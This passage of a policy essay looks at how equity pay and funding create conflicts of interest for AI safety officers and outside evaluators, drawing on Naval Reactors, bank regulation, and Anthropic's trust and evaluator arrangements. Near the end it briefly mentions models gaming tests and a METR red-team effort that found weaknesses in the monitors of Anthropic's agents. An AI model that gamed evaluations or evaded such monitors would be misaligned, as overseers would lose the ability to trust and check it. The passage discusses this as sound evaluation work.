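Navy Secretary John Lehman censured Rickover by letter on 21 May 1985, more than three years after he retired. Lehman also fined General Dynamics $676,283, ten times the value of the gifts. Rickover said his conscience was clear and that no gift had ever affected his decisions.

Rickover may have been right about the decisions. In the late 1970s, he accused Electric Boat of inflating its claims for cost overruns and pressed for a fraud investigation, even though the company was his benefactor. But he could have been strict with the company about money and more lenient elsewhere without noticing, and nobody can now check whether he was.

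The gifts to Rickover averaged about $4,200 a year, far less than the stock an AI company gives a safety officer, but they show that a government salary alone doesn't stop an official from accepting a contractor's gifts. Rickover controlled hiring and promotion in the office, which made it hard for his staff to report him. The gifts became public only after he left, when a former executive with a grudge against the contractor disclosed them.

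### Where directors and engineers went next

At least three of the six directors who followed Rickover and have since left joined the board of a company that builds nuclear-powered ships or supplies their reactors, or of its parent:

| Director | Left Naval Reactors | Later board seat |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce DeMars | 1996 | McDermott International, then the parent of the reactor supplier Babcock & Wilcox, from 1997 |
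| Kirkland Donald | 2012 | Huntington Ingalls Industries, from 2017, and its chairman from 2020 |
| John Richardson | 2015 | BWX Technologies, which makes naval reactors and their fuel, from 2020 |

None of these appointments is evidence that the director had favoured the company. Donald waited more than four years before his appointment, and Richardson spent four years running the Navy before his. A supplier also has good reasons to want a director who knows exactly what the Navy will reject.

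But such seats can pay as much as a serving admiral earns, and usually part of the fee is in stock. A Naval Reactors director who never owned a contractor's shares in office may therefore expect to receive some later. An engineer at headquarters who sees three former bosses on contractors' boards might conclude that it is unwise to antagonize those companies. No one appears to have tested whether these prospects make anyone at Naval Reactors more lenient, as researchers have done for credit analysts and SEC lawyers.

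Much earlier, in 1964, three of Rickover's most senior staff, Harry Mandil, Robert Panoff and Theodore Rockwell, left to found the engineering firm MPR Associates, whose clients have included power companies and federal agencies. Their case is milder than the board seats, because they sold their expertise widely and did not join a company they had overseen. But they showed their former colleagues that nuclear experience could be worth more outside the government.

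### Judging its own reactors

Naval Reactors directs the design of the reactors, supports them at sea and decides whether they are safe. Its engineers gain nothing when Fluor's profits rise, but they have built their careers on nuclear-powered ships. If the Navy lost confidence in those ships, the office would have little to do.

The office also has to secure funding for its work. In July 2026, it advertised on USAJOBS for a manager who would brief members of Congress "to ensure funding" for naval nuclear propulsion and defend cost estimates of more than $3 billion a year. If an engineer found a serious fault in a new reactor, that manager would have the awkward task of explaining it to Congress.

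Congress has recognised this conflict elsewhere. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave civilian regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Naval Reactors kept both roles. A section of the U.S. Code, *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025), forbids spending federal money on having the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license the Energy Department's defence facilities. The commission has reviewed naval reactor designs, but only as an adviser.

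The arrangement leaves a lot to one person's judgement, as an early decision shows. The Navy's first prototype reactor had so many automatic safety shut-offs that it couldn't keep running. Rickover disabled some of them, and the reactor worked. He was probably right to do so, but he was also the person who most needed the reactor to run.

The office has also missed problems of its own. In 2014 the Navy announced it was expelling at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina. They had shared answers to the exams that qualified instructors to run the training reactors. Although the office prides itself on checking the people who do the checking, the ring went undetected for at least seven years, until a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

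Defenders of the arrangement argue that combining the two roles makes the office more careful. When one organisation designs a machine and another approves it, each can blame the other after an accident. The director of Naval Reactors can't do this because he or she is responsible for both. The director's eight-year term also makes it likely that he or she will still be in office when a bad decision causes trouble. The deputy manager from the 1960s recalled that the fear of one serious accident was always in the back of everyone's mind, because it would have devastated the prospects of a nuclear navy.

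That fear is a good reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about near misses. The office is also not responsible for everything that can go wrong on a ship. When the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard, a Navy inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and let in water, after which the reactor shut down. Rickover was not responsible for the pipework, so others could be blamed. But the reactor's operating rules, which protected it from cooling too fast, did not allow a quick restart when the crew needed power to reach the surface. The office later wrote a faster restart procedure.

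Naval Reactors has an excellent overall safety record. The Department of Energy reports that in more than 75 years the programme has had no reactor accident, and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. This is the programme's own account, but surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency and state governments also found no discernible effect on environmental radioactivity.

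It is much harder to say how much credit the separation from contractors deserves, because Naval Reactors also had careful recruitment, long training, generous budgets and an unusually stubborn founder. The Soviet navy's record suggests that removing private profit is not enough. Nobody who designed, built or ran its submarines owned shares in a contractor, yet it had several serious reactor accidents. One aboard the K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine in 1985 killed ten.

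At Naval Reactors, the same people make safety and design decisions, but they own almost no stock in the businesses that would profit from their approval. An AI company that combined the two functions and kept paying everyone in equity would copy the riskier part of this arrangement without the financial independence. This weakens any comparison OpenAI, whose safety teams report to a research leader, could draw with Naval Reactors to defend its own structure.

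### What works only with a single customer

Naval Reactors has power over its contractors partly because it buys everything they make for the programme. Under Bowman, the government set the laboratory contractors' fee in advance, based on an agreed amount of work, and paid no bonus for finishing early. Cutting corners would not have raised the fee, and a contractor's main financial interest was in satisfying Naval Reactors so that its contract would be renewed after five or ten years. The contractors therefore depended on their overseer for future income, whereas safety officers at an AI company depend on the company they oversee.

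The office did not go that far with shipbuilders, whose contracts rewarded them for saving time and money. It was also less able to stop using them, because only two private yards could build nuclear-powered ships. This left the Navy almost as dependent on General Dynamics as the company was on the Navy.

A sole customer can also make demands that a private company would otherwise resist. Krahn wrote that contractors generally didn't make major staff changes without first consulting Naval Reactors, which also set the selection and training standards for some of their most important safety jobs. A contractor accepts this because it can't sell a submarine reactor to anyone else. An AI company with millions of paying customers could refuse similar demands from the government and lose only one customer.

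Delays could also hurt an AI company more than they hurt a submarine contractor. When Naval Reactors stops work on a submarine, the Navy waits longer for it and taxpayers usually pay much of the cost. The contractor has no other customers who could switch to a rival. If a government engineer stopped the release of an AI model, the company could lose sales the same week and would have a strong reason to challenge the decision in court or in Congress.

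Other features of this separation don't require the government to buy anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at civilian power plants, which sell their electricity to the public. It pays the inspectors itself, forbids its staff to own shares in the companies it regulates, and limits inspectors to seven years at a plant. Plant owners accept the inspectors because running a reactor requires the commission's licence. A government inspector at an AI company would have the salary and independence of a Naval Reactors representative, but no power to stop the work, because no US law requires a licence to release an AI model.

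## Ways to reduce the dependence, and what each costs

An AI company can make its safety officers more independent by changing their contracts, without waiting for a licensing law. In the earlier example, an officer with $10 million in equity, $6 million of it unvested, could expect to lose about $1.2 million by blocking a release. The table uses the same formula to show that officer's expected loss under different contract terms.

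| Change to the officer's terms | Cost of blocking | Main loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.20 million | Share price and unvested shares |
| Severance that replaces lost wages | $1.15 million | Share price and unvested shares |
| Sale of vested shares into a diversified fund | $0.92 million | Unvested shares |
| Full vesting on dismissal | $0.74 million | Share price |
| Fund units in place of all shares, vesting on the same dates | $0.65 million | Unvested fund units |
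| A board committee that cuts the chance of dismissal to 2 per cent | $0.64 million | Share price |
| Full vesting on dismissal, with guaranteed access to share sales | $0.55 million | Share price |
| Extra salary of equal value in place of equity | $0.19 million | Wages |
| No company equity | $0.05 million | Wages |

### Cash instead of equity

Scholl (2024), in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, proposed that AI companies pay cash to the people responsible for warning of danger. An officer with no company equity would face only the $50,000 in expected lost wages.

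Blocking a release costs an officer more if the company replaces the missing equity with salary. If OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year were replaced with cash, an officer on a $555,000 salary would earn about $2.06 million a year and lose $1.9 million over eleven months out of work. With a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected loss from blocking a release would be about $190,000. That is less than a sixth of the original figure, but the officer would still have a large salary to lose.

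Readers of Scholl's proposal worried about the expense. One estimated that mid-level researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take an extra $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of those researchers work on evaluations. Giving each of 100 safety staff $1.5 million a year in cash instead of stock would take $150 million a year. Cash is hardly scarce now, since Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares, according to Mowshowitz.

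The officers may object to replacing equity with cash more than the company does. Anyone who chose cash over Anthropic stock in early 2024 missed a roughly twentyfold rise in the company's valuation over the next two years. If safety jobs pay less than jobs building models, some good people will build models instead. The company could offer extra cash to make up for the lost chance of a windfall, but nobody knows in advance what that chance is worth.

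The company would also have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator. A researcher who moved into evaluation for a year would have to swap equity for cash and then swap back, which would discourage people from moving. A new pay policy also wouldn't affect shares people already own, so paying an Anthropic co-founder in cash from now on would leave the $20 billion holding untouched.

### Selling the shares

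For existing holdings, the company could require a broker to sell shares on the day they vest and put the money into a diversified fund. The officer would have no say in the timing, which reduces the risk of insider trading and means investors can't infer anything about the latest test results from the sale.

Selling only the vested shares leaves the officer with $6 million in unvested company stock. The company could convert this stock into fund units that vest on the same dates. The officer would then lose almost nothing if the share price fell, but would still lose $6 million if dismissed.

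A broad fund may own shares in the company. If those shares made up 2 per cent of the fund, a 5 per cent fall in their price would cost an officer with $10 million in the fund about $10,000. A fund that excludes AI companies would avoid this and also remove any stake in rivals.

Tax is a bigger obstacle. US officials who have to sell shares because of a conflict of interest can postpone capital gains tax if they put the money into government bonds or a diversified fund, but company employees don't get this relief. An officer in California who got early shares for almost nothing could owe well over $1 million on a $4 million sale. Most people would owe the tax eventually, but a company that forces an early sale should expect to pay something towards it. A private company must also find a buyer, or buy the shares itself, as OpenAI did in August.

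### Protection after a dismissal

A company that wants to keep paying in equity could promise that all of an officer's shares will vest on dismissal, and that the officer can sell in every tender offer on the same terms as current staff. The officer would then no longer lose shares for displeasing the chief executive. They would still lose $500,000 if the block lowered the share price by 5 per cent, so the cost falls only to $550,000.

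Under this promise, an officer two years into the job would collect $6 million if fired but forfeit it by resigning, so one who already wanted to leave would have a reason to provoke a dismissal. The promise could exclude firings for serious misconduct, but OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired this autumn of the kind of breach that often counts as misconduct. An arbitrator whom neither side can replace would therefore have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

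Vesting on dismissal also doesn't help an officer who resigns in protest or whom the company moves to a job with little power. Some executives' contracts treat a demotion or a large pay cut as a dismissal. A safety officer's contract could treat an overruled veto the same way.

The company could remove the remaining price risk by agreeing to buy the officer's shares at their price before the decision. The shares would then be very close to cash, but would require more paperwork.

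### What banks have to do

Bank regulators dealt with a similar problem after the financial crisis. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, set standards for bankers' pay. Under these standards, banks should set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of the businesses those staff check, make it high enough to attract qualified people, and judge these staff mainly on how well they meet the objectives of their own function.

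European Union law applies the same idea to banks. A compliance officer may earn a bonus for finishing investigations properly, but not for the trading desk's results. The bank's remuneration committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, and the head of risk can go directly to the board in that role. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published any such protections for their heads of safety.

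However, the EU rules also normally require senior bankers, including heads of risk and compliance, to take at least half of any large bonus in shares or similar instruments, and to wait several years for part of it. So even though the bank doesn't base an officer's bonus on its profits, the bonus's value depends on those profits after the bank awards it.

The amounts are much smaller than in AI because a bonus can't exceed one year's fixed pay, or two years' if shareholders agree. For an officer on OpenAI's advertised salary of $555,000, the largest possible bonus would be $1.11 million, less than the company's average stock pay. If half of that bonus came in shares, a 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost the officer about $28,000.

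The Financial Stability Board reports on how well countries apply its standards but can't punish anyone. National supervisors and the European Central Bank handle enforcement. They review banks' pay policies and can order changes, restrict bonuses or demand more capital. For serious failures of governance, EU law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a bank's annual turnover.

Regulators sometimes punish executives as well. In 2018 the British authorities fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. But if an AI company adopted the bank rules voluntarily, no regulator would enforce them.

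A company could also follow the rules but defeat their purpose through the objectives it sets. For example, "Complete all required tests before the planned launch" rewards an officer for meeting the launch date, even though it sounds like a safety objective. A better objective would be based on how many serious faults the officer's team missed and outsiders later found. The effect of the bank rules is hard to measure because regulators also changed capital requirements and directors' duties in the same period.

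### Board control and fixed terms

A board committee at an AI company could appoint the safety officer, set the officer's pay and decide on any dismissal. The committee should also control the team's budget, because a lack of resources can weaken a safety team even if nobody fires its leaders. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, ran short of chips. In the worked example, cutting the chance of dismissal from 10 to 2 per cent lowers the cost of blocking to about $640,000.

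The officer's independence then depends on the committee's. If its members learn about the officer only from the chief executive, they will probably approve whatever the chief executive recommends. They may also lose a direct confrontation, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. Even when the arrangement works, a committee that meets every few weeks will be slow to replace an officer who is bad at the job.

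A fixed term gives the officer more security. The committee could appoint someone for five years, with no second term, and be able to end the appointment early only for serious misconduct or incapacity. If the company broke the agreement, it would pay the officer's salary for the rest of the term. An officer earning $555,000 a year who was dismissed halfway through would receive about $1.4 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, so the severance protects the officer but does little to deter the company from breaking the agreement.

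The ban on a second term matters because Italian town auditors seem to have gone easy on mayors who could reappoint them. But a fixed term protects lenient officers as well as strict ones. It might also leave a company with an officer whose expertise is out of date, since five years is a long time in AI. In the final year, the officer will also be looking for another job.

### Paid cooling-off periods

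A paid cooling-off period is meant to reduce the influence of a possible next job. After leaving, the person receives a salary for perhaps a year and can't work for any company they judged during that time. It suits outside evaluators best, because the credit analysts who rated their future employers generously did so shortly before joining them.

For a safety officer employed by an AI company, the same rule could backfire. The officer doesn't judge the rivals that might hire them, so a year's ban on joining one would remove little bias. It would also make the officer more dependent on their present employer, because leaving would mean a year away from the newest models, which would damage their skills and reputation.

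If ten evaluators left each year on salaries of $300,000, paying them to wait a year would cost $3 million. The legal obstacle is harder to overcome, because California voids noncompete agreements and requiring the wait would probably take a statute. Federal law already bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they examined, though they receive no pay for waiting.

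Some evaluators may also do better work because they hope an AI company will notice it. A long ban weakens that motive too.

### Anthropic's trustees and Class E shares

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through a single Class T share, which has no economic value. If the trustees are as financially disinterested as Anthropic intends, a fall in the share price shouldn't affect their choice of directors.

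Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four have careers outside the AI industry, which is good for their independence. But none built a career in AI safety, and at least two have another organisation to run, so they depend on other people to tell them when a model is dangerous.

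The trust could make more difference by insisting that the directors it elects control the appointment and pay of the officer who approves releases.

Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders. According to Anthropic's filing, the shares have no economic rights and let holders vote only on certain limited matters. On their own, they would give a safety officer a vote without a stake in the share price, but employees also hold ordinary stock and options. Employees therefore still have a financial interest in the outcome when they vote on whether to join the founders in overruling the trust.

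A safety officer who held only Class E shares and drew a cash salary would have a vote but no such interest. Anthropic could offer those terms without creating a new kind of share.

### Does giving the money away help?

Under the pledge to give away 80 per cent, an Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion would give $16 billion to charity and keep $4 billion. If blocking a release lowered the share price by 5 per cent, the founder would lose $200 million and the charities $800 million.

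The more the founder cares about the gift, the less the pledge reduces the conflict. A founder who didn't care about it at all would count only the $200 million kept. One who valued a dollar given half as much as a dollar kept would count $600 million, and one who valued both equally would count the full $1 billion.

A generous billionaire may even care more about the money that goes to charity than the money they keep. Another $200 million would hardly change how someone with $4 billion lives. But if a good health charity can save a life for about $5,000, as some charity evaluators estimate, $800 million could save 160,000 people. A sincere donor could persuade themselves that delaying a model would let those people die, and approve the model with a clear conscience.

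The same donor presumably also cares about the people an unsafe model would harm, unlike someone who only wants to be rich. But the loss to the charity is easy to calculate, while the estimate of the model's risk may rest on a few ambiguous tests, and that ambiguity is enough for the donor's judgment to drift.

Matching donations of equity ties an officer more closely to the share price. Anthropic once advertised a programme that matched employees' equity donations three to one. Suppose an officer with $10 million in shares pledges half of them under that kind of programme. With the match, the charity expects $20 million in shares, so a 5 per cent fall costs it $1 million. The officer also loses $250,000 on the shares they keep. An officer who cared equally about both losses would count $1.25 million, two and a half times the $500,000 they would lose without a pledge.

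A completed gift works much better than a promise to give. If the donor hands over the shares now and the charity sells them and buys a diversified fund, a later safety decision can't change the amount given. Anthropic's founders could do this without losing control of the company. A single Class F share gives them a majority of the votes, and Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98 per cent of their other shares and still have a say in how to use the Class F share. A founder serving as Responsible Scaling Officer could therefore complete the gift as soon as the lock-up permits.

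Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Staff who care about the fund's work have a reason to want the share price to rise even if they own no shares.

### Evaluators inside the company, and who pays them

The remaining option is for someone else to employ the people who judge the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess models during training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law covering all the leading companies.

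Six staff from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, moved into Anthropic's offices in October. Anthropic can't stop them from publishing their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redaction is reasonable, because a report on weak safeguards could help criminals, but somebody outside Anthropic should be able to check what the company removed.

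Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator employed elsewhere also doesn't depend on that company's chief executive for a bonus or promotion. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

METR and Accenture, a large consulting firm that is also evaluating Anthropic's models, are funded very differently. METR's money comes mainly from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from the staff of the leading ones. However, it uses a lot of free access to their models, which a company could withdraw. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so donations can support a serious organisation, at least while donors remain interested.

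Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. Each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that no such system exists yet.

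Accenture is less vulnerable to pressure than a small evaluator would be. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 per cent of that. But Faculty, the specialist business leading the work, is far smaller, and its managers may care a great deal about keeping the contract. Accenture also sells AI services to other companies, so a damning report on Claude could embarrass its sales staff.

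Other evaluators think it is right to charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair payment and for modelling AI evaluation on larger, established industries. Fees can support more evaluators than donations can, but they threaten independence when the company being judged also chooses who gets the fee, as factories in Gujarat did under the old rules.

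Illinois enacted a version of that arrangement in July 2026. From January 2028, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Auditors hired by the company they audit have a reason to keep it happy, even if the law calls them independent.

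A public body could collect a compulsory levy from AI companies, assign the evaluators and set their pay. The levy would be cheap. If five companies each had 30 evaluators, at a full cost of $600,000 a person per year, the total would be $90 million a year, or $18 million per company. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its share would be less than three hours' revenue.

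Companies that pay the levy must not be able to choose who supervises them. Before the financial crisis, some American lenders could choose between regulators that were funded by fees from the firms they supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 and had to sell itself to Bank of America the following year. Congress later abolished the office.

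Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's staff. Such supervisors can become too friendly with the bank, and they depend on their own superiors. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012 after seven months. She alleged that it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and the courts dismissed her lawsuit, but in recordings she had secretly made, her colleagues were strikingly deferential to Goldman.

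Friendships can also weaken METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. He also considers METR too small, which is hard to dispute. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so if all six of its people at Anthropic come from that group, teams of the same size at four companies would take 24 of the 25.

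### Who would take the job at government pay

Evaluators who worked for the government would earn far less than AI companies offer. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, or roughly $190,000. That is about a third of the salary OpenAI offered its head of preparedness, and the government jobs come with no stock.

Skilled people have taken those jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, left to become the institute's chief technology officer. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The US government's smaller institute hired Paul Christiano in 2024 to lead its safety work, although federal rules cap most specialists' pay at about $200,000.

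This shows that some able people would come, but not that enough would. Some recruits had probably already earned enough at AI companies that they could afford to take a government salary. Hiring them is fine if they sell any shares that create a conflict of interest, but relying on such people limits the supply. A public body that needed 150 evaluators would also have to hire people with student loans and no savings.

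Government institutes may find it harder to keep evaluators than to recruit them. Jasmine Wang led a team at the British institute before moving to OpenAI. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The first director of the US institute left in February 2025, soon after a change of president, and the government renamed the institute a few months later. An evaluator deciding whether to give up an AI company's salary will want to know that the government job will still exist after the next election.

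Higher public pay would help. Congress already lets financial regulators pay more than ordinary civil service rates because they compete with banks for staff. An AI evaluation body paying $400,000 still wouldn't attract researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions, but it needs few of them as long as it has people who can run difficult tests, notice when a model is gaming them, and explain the results.

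### Whether anyone would listen to them

A commenter on Scholl's proposal made the best case for leaving safety officers' equity alone. When an officer with millions in stock raises an alarm, colleagues take it seriously because they know it is costing the officer money. They also see the officer as one of their own. An officer on a flat salary may look like an opponent who loses no money by stopping a release.

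Scholl replied that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they lost by giving the warning. If it does, he argued, the company's system for managing risk is broken. The commenter agreed but didn't expect companies to fix it, and still thought they should pay risk evaluators in cash.

Their disagreement depends on how often an officer objects to dangerous models and how often management listens, and nobody has measured either. Suppose a company develops ten dangerous models. An officer with equity objects to three, and management listens every time, so three releases stop. An officer paid in cash objects to eight, and management listens half the time, so four stop. If management listened to the second officer only a quarter of the time, just two would stop, and the company would be better off with the officer who has equity.

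Companies can give a safety officer standing without granting stock. Ellul and Yerramilli counted high rank and high pay as signs of a strong risk officer at a bank, and the pay can be in cash. An officer who sits on the executive team, earns nearly as much cash as the head of research, and has a good technical reputation will be hard to dismiss as an outsider.

Outside evaluators can earn attention by finding things that insiders missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Engineers can check a finding like that themselves, whatever they think of the person who reported it. They can't do the same with a judgement that a model is too risky to release, so an evaluator who makes that judgement needs either the company's trust or the authority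 to stop the release. The job Amodei described in September includes verifying, reporting and assessing, but not the power to stop a release.
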